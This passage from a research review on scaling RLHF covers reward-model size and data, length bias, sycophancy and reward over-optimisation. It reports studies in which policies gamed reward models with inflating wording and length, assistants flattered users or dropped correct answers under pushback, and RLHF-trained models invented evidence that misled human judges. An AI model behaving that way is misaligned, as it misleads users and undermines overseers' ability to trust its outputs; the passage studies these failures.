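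Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they also trained reward models on about 800,000 existing preference comparisons, without the forum data. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 66.2% to 68.1%. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy in choosing the correct answer rose from 68.0% to 79.0%. On MATH questions, however, the two models were almost level, at 79.0% and 79.4%.

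Wang and colleagues attribute some of the flat results to style. Early in training, their reward model was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure and left the first about the same, so the model gradually relied less on length. This improvement can lower a reward model's test score if the people or models that judged the test answers favour long replies. After correcting for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human judgements, though not on GPT-4's. Training on more data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

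Disagreement between raters also limits how much any reward model can improve, except on questions with correct answers. If 70 out of 100 people prefer reply A, even a reward model that always picks A will match only 70% of their individual choices. An accuracy of 68% on single votes may therefore be close to the maximum, and a two-point gain could be a large part of the possible improvement.

The gains from scale may also depend on the form of the reward model. The usual kind outputs a single number, while a generative reward model writes out its verdict and sometimes its reasons. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output a number did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The comparison included models from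 more than one developer, so they probably differed in more than size.

Raychev and colleagues found large benefits from bigger generative judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, they tried judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict produced the best policy, so a bigger judge helped even when it was already larger than the policy. For verdict-only judges, each doubling of judge size added 136 Elo points in a linear fit, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. Size helped less consistently for judges that reasoned first, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

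They also found that the most accurate judge was not always the best one to train on. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak rating. For one such judge, an earlier training checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A fixed test set contains stories written before the policy changed, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how the judge will rate the stories the policy learns to write. This is a reason to be cautious about every accuracy curve in this literature, including Bai and colleagues'.

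The ratings came from a model trained on Reddit votes, and they matched the voters' preferences 79% of the time on stories the model was not trained on. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. This repetition is not visible in a single story, but someone who read ten would probably not call that version the best. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare policies trained with the two types of judge, it chose those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

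### More comparisons

Reward-model accuracy in Bai and colleagues' experiments also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons adds about as much accuracy as going from 50,000 to 100,000, so each additional point of accuracy requires more new comparisons than the previous one.

The comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. A reward model trained on all of Anthropic's data predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from the original model, 70% between replies selected by best-of-N, and 67% between replies from the weekly RLHF policies. When both replies are good, the difference between them is smaller. Bai and colleagues concluded that further RLHF should bring diminishing returns once a policy's scores are high enough, which was one of their reasons for collecting fresh comparisons.

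The variety of the prompts matters as well as the number of examples. Hou and colleagues tested this with about 11,000 mathematics questions. Five solutions to every question give roughly 55,000 examples, as do forty solutions to an eighth of the questions. For datasets of equal size, more questions produced a better reward model than more solutions per question, as measured by best-of-N on MATH problems. The labels recorded whether solutions were correct, so the result may not carry over to preferences. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, gives some support from preference training. It reports that adding data by repeating prompts did not necessarily improve DPO results.

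The source of the comparisons can matter more than their quantity. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. It predicted Chatbot Arena votes with 62.8% accuracy when trained on StackExchange, 60.2% on Quora and 55.1% on Reddit. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%. Votes on mathematics answers apparently contain much information about what people like in a chat reply, perhaps because people prefer clear and relevant answers in both settings.

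Forum votes also helped most when direct comparisons were scarce. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter reward model on the 15 million forum pairs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary preference datasets. With a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena votes by 1.6 points, from 63.3% to 64.9%. With 800,000 comparisons, it added only 0.6 points.

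Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a mathematical reason for this slow growth. They treat training as a selection problem in which the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve and comparisons help to identify the best one. Each tenfold increase in the number of random draws from a bell curve improves the best draw by less than the one before. The best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

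From this model they derive that the improvement in quality grows at most as

√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons, provided that the policy may move far enough from its starting point to make use of them. If one takes this rule at face value, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 25%. To test it, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and built datasets of up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these and used them to select replies. The rule fitted the results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation, and did better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. However, a 70-billion-parameter reward model made all of the comparisons and also measured the improvement. Human raters change their minds and have different tastes, and extra comparisons from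 them may be worth more or less than this.

### More samples, steps and prompts

During reinforcement learning, the policy can generate several replies to each prompt and learn from the differences in their scores. Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 replies per prompt. Most of the gain came from going from one to four. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, going from 4 to 16 raised the five-benchmark average only from 53.5 to 53.6. With the smaller reward model, the average rose from 52.3 to 53.0. On AlignBench, performance dropped significantly at 16 replies.

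Longer training gave a similar result. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy as it trained on them. The reward rose throughout, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly at first and only marginally after that, so the reward alone was a poor guide to later progress on those benchmarks.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each reply against the others for the same prompt and needs no separate model to predict rewards. With the larger reward model and four replies per prompt, the averages were 53.5 and 53.6. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccuracy in the reward model is the real limit.

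Shen and colleagues added five million new prompts, mostly from open sources, to the one million they already had, but the results did not improve. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then fell. The policy's replies to about 90% of the new prompts got reward scores above 0.5, which should have meant that they were better than the reference answers. When the researchers read the replies, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained wording patterns that inflated the score.

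Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, comparing scores within each subject, and trained on mathematics and code before adding other tasks. Prompt selection alone let the smaller model keep improving between 2,000 and 4,000 steps, when ordinary training made no further progress. Performance got worse when they raised the selected share to 20% or 50%, and they concluded that good training prompts are scarce.

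Training improved scores for longer when the reward was harder to exploit. On tasks with an automatic check, such as running code, scores improved for the whole run. When a reward model compared the reply with a known correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. When it could compare the reply only with one selected by another reward model, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. This helps to explain why developers could greatly increase reinforcement learning for mathematics and code without getting the same benefit in open-ended chat.

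Shen and colleagues also report that their RLHF was only about as good as sampling five replies from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. The trained policy takes less compute to use, but the comparison suggests that optimisation had improved it only modestly.

Human evaluators gave the 150-billion-parameter model an overall score of 67.6 with the new recipe, compared with 64.4 with ordinary RLHF, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Of the five categories tested, only science and mathematics improved significantly when taken separately. Creative writing, which depends most on taste, gained 2.5 points (p = 0.09). These results are useful evidence that people can notice the effect of better prompts and a better order of training. They do not measure the effect of scale, because the evaluators did not assess the smaller model or the runs with more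 prompts.

### Who judged the results

Human judges compared the trained policies in only two of the experiments below, and only one of these, by Bai and colleagues, covered several model sizes. The 2026 experiments by Raychev and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues cover wider ranges of some variables but use learned models as judges.

| What was scaled | Range | Measure | Result | Did people judge it? |
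|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Hou and colleagues | 9 to 200 billion parameters | Mathematics, code and science benchmarks | Gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% | No |
| Policy, Bai and colleagues | Up to 52 billion | Elo scores from win rates | Gain roughly constant | Yes |
| Policy, Shen and colleagues | About 25 and 150 billion | Mixed test set | Advantage over ordinary RLHF held | Only at the larger size |
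| Policy, Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Story ratings by a 32-billion-parameter model | Higher peaks, but earlier decline with judges that reasoned first | No |
| Reward model, Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | Accuracy on crowdworkers' choices | Rose roughly with the logarithm of size | They made the choices, but did not judge a policy |
| Reward model, Hou and colleagues | 9 and 32 billion | Reasoning benchmarks and AlignBench | Larger was better for reasoning, worse on AlignBench | No |
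| Reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* | 7 to 72 billion | ArenaHard, AIME25 and code | Larger was better on the first two, little change on code | No |
| Reward model and forum votes, Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion; up to 15 million pairs | Loss on twelve test sets | Better at spotting flaws and, at large sizes, correct answers; no clear trend for preferences | Some test sets recorded people's choices |
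| Reward model, Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 14 billion | Story ratings by a 32-billion-parameter model | Larger was usually better, even beyond the policy's size | No |
| Comparisons, Aouad and colleagues | Up to 300,000 | Score from a 70-billion-parameter reward model | Grew with the square root of the logarithm | No |
| Replies per prompt, Hou and colleagues | 1 to 16 | Benchmarks | Most of the gain came by four | No |
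| Length of training, Hou and colleagues | More than 200,000 prompts | Reward and benchmarks | Reward kept rising after benchmark scores levelled off | No |
| Training prompts, Shen and colleagues | 1 to 6 million | Mixed test set | No improvement | No |

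## How well raters' preferences track truth and usefulness

Researchers can only tell whether a preferred reply is also truer or more useful by checking it against something other than another preference. Studies that do this find that raters usually prefer correct replies to incorrect ones. But raters also tend to prefer replies that are longer, sound more confident or agree with the user, so a policy can get a higher reward by producing such replies without becoming more accurate.

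### Agreement between raters

In the 2022 studies, two of OpenAI's labellers agreed on the better reply 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time. Such figures limit how often a reward model can predict one rater's choice. If a share p of raters prefers the more popular reply in a pair, two raters picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

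If a share p of raters prefers the more popular reply in every pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the more popular reply would then match 84% of individual choices. But if some pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the rest, the same rate of agreement would mean that a reward model could match at most 73% of choices. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data, so they may have had little room to improve.

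Even a reward model that predicts raters' preferences as accurately as possible can favor false or unhelpful answers, because raters make mistakes. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but more comparisons reinforce the mistakes that raters share. Agreement rates do not reveal shared mistakes, since raters who all believed the same false claim would agree every time.

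### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions, forum votes on technical answers, and machine-made comparisons of chat replies. They calculated each model's win rate against the fine-tuned model it started from.

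| Data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, trained on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For the third column, the researchers sorted replies by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On general questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 between replies of similar length, about 2% of the total gain. This share is a rough estimate because few replies from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

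For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to replies of a chosen length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with a real reward model. However, language models judged the comparisons, and the researchers warn that such judges may themselves favour long replies.

Length alone does not explain the wins either. When the researchers kept the longest of eight replies from the starting model, those replies were longer than the length-trained policy's on general questions and chat, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length under a KL penalty evidently changed the content too, perhaps because the penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the policy wrote more by adding detail. A longer answer may well be more useful to someone who asks how to repair a bicycle. The experiment shows that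 the reward rose mainly through length on two of the datasets, but not that the replies got worse.

Singhal and colleagues also tested several ways to control length, none of which worked in every setting. In one, they balanced the comparisons so that the preferred reply was shorter as often as it was longer. On general questions, this removed the link between score and length (the correlation went from 0.72 to −0.13), but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The model had apparently learned little about those preferences besides length. A different change to its training roughly halved the correlation and maintained accuracy. Rescaling the reward during reinforcement learning cut the average answer to general questions from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges liked the shorter answers about equally. On the other two datasets, the judges preferred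 the ordinary policy's replies.

### Confident wording

Checking a reply's facts takes a rater longer than seeing its length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source text lowered it much less.

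Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, with scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included a text written for a different request. Raters nearly always scored it lower, as they should, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

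In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in ordinary replies and more in authoritative ones. They also reported more factual errors in uncertain replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased, but a confident tone affected which errors raters noticed.

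Style was sometimes a useful guide to accuracy. The researchers found fewer factual errors in replies with complex language, so a rater who took technical vocabulary as a sign of knowledge would usually have been right in this sample.

Preference training may also make models more assertive, but this is less certain. Quality and assertiveness scores were correlated (0.68), and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of similar quality. But those models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They suggest using trained and well-paid raters, or combining several raters' judgements, but they tested neither. Asking raters more specific questions has been better tested, since DeepMind's raters agreed more when they judged Sparrow against particular rules.

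### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

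To test whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model that used only these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so raters were not simply choosing flattery over truth, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

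Researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on replies to 266 misconceptions, including the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One reply corrected the user without giving reasons, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third agreed convincingly. The reward model scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeable reply, because the researchers had chosen each one as the best of 4,096, and a reward model might score almost any full reply above a terse one. The explained correction was a fairer comparison and usually scored above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

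Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues expected them to be better judges because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Users who rate replies to their own false claims may do worse. OpenAI faced this risk in practice with GPT-4o in 2025.

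The researchers suggest pooling more raters' judgements, which helps if most people are right. If five raters choose independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the true reply, their majority chooses it about 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority chooses it about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Pooling therefore reduces errors that only a few raters make, but gives widely held misconceptions more influence.

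Sharma and colleagues also tried a remedy for sycophancy that needs no new raters. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N sampling chose less sycophantic replies with this version than with the ordinary reward model. When the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, whereas a perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have done so about 25% of the time.

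Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. In a separate test, best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference comparisons cannot be its only source.

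In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every later checkpoint showed this behaviour. If the objection named an alternative, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This points to post-training as the source, but post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which optimisation amplifies a bias in the preference comparisons, and propose a penalty on agreement to cancel it.

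### More convincing or more correct

Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers prepared replies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies and tested whether people could still tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote a Python program. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

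Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each question and could see the passage, but it would take about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to skim. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF. Each group covered 250 questions.

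For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies with two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated their human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The programming experiment used this substitute for human feedback during training, but people judged the results.

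| Task and reward | Change in share of outputs judged correct | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but people accepted more of the outputs. When the reward was based on verdicts, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the increase did not come from the trained policy failing on different questions.

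The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible judges could not explain the result. Carelessness could not explain it either, at least for the programs, because judges spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs. On the passage questions, both versions invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more plausible and its arguments were less likely to contain contradictions. Its programs were harder to read because they had more complicated structures and fewer separate functions. One of them passed every test the judge wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

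As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the original reward. The judges had therefore become worse mainly because of what that reward measured, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, in training on the passage questions, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They estimate that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only by how it sounded.

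Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy also stayed near 50% when they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model, so most of the improvement came from access to the passages.

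The review did not repeat the human study, the second passage experiment or the training on programs, so nobody has shown that Wen and colleagues measured their judges incorrectly. It does undermine their claim that the effect came from standard training, because a developer would normally let the policy read the text it was being asked about. The flaw in the programming task was smaller, because the policy saw an incomplete problem in only about a third of cases.

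Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters cannot check everything either. This defence is reasonable for the reward model, given that Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often missed broken links. It is weaker for the policy, which had no honest way to earn the reward on most questions. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor the reward model can tell what is true, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens when they can.

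The corrected run is also one of the better results for preference training. A reward model fitted to general preferences improved accuracy by 23 points, even though the reward included no labels for correct answers. It is not known whether people would have caught the remaining errors.

### Help for raters

Wen and colleagues' judges were already experienced, and the researchers had dropped the weakest candidates after a trial, keeping 35 of 45 for the passages and 10 of 20 for the programs. They did not compare judges of different skill or give anyone more time, so the experiment shows that competent people in a hurry can be misled, but not whether better-qualified raters or more time would help.

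Raters could also use another model's critique of a reply, tests written by a model, or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues recommend research on such aids but did not try any. They point out that most earlier evaluations of these methods, except Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques, did not use subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary mistakes may miss those a policy has learned to hide.

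Showing raters evidence, as DeepMind did with Sparrow, helps most if the evidence comes from a real source. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its own evidence, and one rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

The researchers also tried to detect misleading outputs without human help, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the researchers' own RLHF policy.

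### When people prefer advice that may not help them

Requests for personal advice, unlike questions about passages, often have no correct answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the replies, although the concept depends on human judgement. They also find sycophancy hard to distinguish from related behaviour. For example, a sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker could be flattery or good advice.

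*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) partly answers this objection, because its experiments measured how people reacted to advice about a conflict with someone else. Participants who talked to a sycophantic assistant were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who talked to a less agreeable one. But they rated their assistant's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. Training on these ratings would have favoured the sycophantic assistant.

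The effect extended beyond people who might be expected to be vulnerable. An exploratory analysis suggests one cause: the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view. The experiments compared assistants rather than training methods, so they do not show that RLHF caused the sycophancy. They also measured participants' intentions rather than their later actions, and an apology is not always the right response to a quarrel. Still, bad advice may also harm an absent third party, whose ratings are not included in ordinary preference data.

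### Whose preferences the data record

OpenAI and Anthropic had relied on small groups of raters for much of their 2022 data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Participants described their background and how they wanted an AI model to behave, and each rating is linked to the rater's profile. The researchers deliberately included conversations about values and cultural controversies, where people are likely to disagree.

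According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised training, participants wrote their own opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest and compared two of its replies at each later turn. So they judged answers to their own requests, whereas OpenAI's labellers had to guess what a customer wanted.

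Data that link each choice to a rater's profile can help explain why raters disagree. Suppose that 60% of people want a direct answer to a political question and 40% want a survey of opinions. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake or changes their mind. Without knowing who made each choice, a developer cannot distinguish this disagreement from carelessness. A single reward model fitted to the pooled choices will score the direct answer higher for everyone, including the 40% who consistently want the survey. With the linked data, researchers can look for such groups and train on their preferences separately.

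The dataset covers many countries but averages only 20 people in each. Only the British and American samples, of 300 people each, match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone took part in English. Wider recruitment also solves a different problem from the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A representative sample can show what a population wants from an assistant, but on a factual question it may share the population's misconceptions.

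## What theory and simulation say about optimising a learned reward

Researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of replies at every stage of training to see where over-optimisation begins, and that many human judgements are too expensive to collect. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward in advance, so a program can score every reply with it. They can also use mathematical analysis, without running any training, to work out where training would end if it continued to its exact optimum. Both methods depend on assumptions that real training meets only in part.

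### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model replaced the human raters of ordinary RLHF and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, and these correspond to the reward model in ordinary RLHF. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

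One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Out of 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are as erratic as this, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves:

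best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how quickly the gain wears off. Both constants differ between methods and reward models.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-N. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. At d = 5 the gain would fall back to zero, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion replies per prompt. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). This formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where the curve's slope is infinite, as Gao and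 colleagues acknowledge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) chose its best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested it for N up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it. A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the earlier paper's reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for reply length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

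### Why the true score falls

Some loss is unavoidable whenever a reward model is noisy. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. The expected true score of a selected reply is then

proxy score × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

with scores measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but it never falls, so noise of this kind cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

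They attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Bai and colleagues found a failure that fits this explanation. Their reward model scored a confident but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, whereas the reward model was trained only on model-generated text.

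Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a great deal, while going over the same 2,000 four times gave no improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues later saw larger policies decline earlier in training when the judge reasoned before choosing, so the similar peaks found for two sizes in 2022 may not be general.

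Although the KL penalty is part of the standard objective, it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Their formula also gives a reason for collecting fresh comparisons. On the reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 ends with no gain. If the developers stop halfway, train a new reward model on comparisons of the current policy's replies and continue, each half gains about 1.3, for a total of about 2.6. Gao and colleagues did not test this experimentally, and the calculation assumes that the distances add up and that the new reward model is as good for the new policy as the first was for the old one. The second assumption is doubtful, because comparisons get harder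 as replies improve.

These results apply to human raters only to the extent that the gold model is a good stand-in for them. Its labels were always consistent, while two of OpenAI's labellers disagreed about a quarter of the time. The proxies came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, which may have made their errors more alike. The simulation also counts any reply the gold model scores highly as good, including replies that only look right to a rater. It is therefore reasonable to expect quality to rise and then fall in real training, but the simulation can't be used to predict the divergence at which the fall will start.

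Bai and colleagues found signs of over-optimisation in a split-data test using real raters' choices, but the test may detect over-optimisation too late because the two reward models it compares can share errors.

### How far the data allow a policy to move

A developer who cannot see the true reward needs some other way to decide how far the policy should go. Aouad and colleagues, whose rule for the value of extra comparisons appeared earlier, also derived a limit for the KL divergence, K. If the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

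σ√(2K)

A policy with a KL divergence, K, of 2 can therefore gain at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes four times the divergence. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit of the same form, with roughly log M in place of K. The lower of the two limits applies, so K should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, and a policy that moves further than its data support risks over-optimisation.

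The rule gives the size of an increase but not a starting value, because the second limit also depends on how much developers can learn about replies to one prompt from comparisons for another, which nobody knows for a real assistant. The rule seems to hold when raters are noisy. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, a third of them changed, and the predicted growth with M still fitted the results almost as well. But the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs before they know anything about the replies' quality. Developers who collect new comparisons on each improved policy, as Anthropic did, don't meet that condition.

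### The exact optimum, and how it amplifies a small preference

A short derivation shows why the formula for the best policy, given earlier, is exact. With π₀ as the starting policy and r(y) as the score of reply y, the developer wants the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The formula is π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged as for DPO, it gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If one puts this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

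J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

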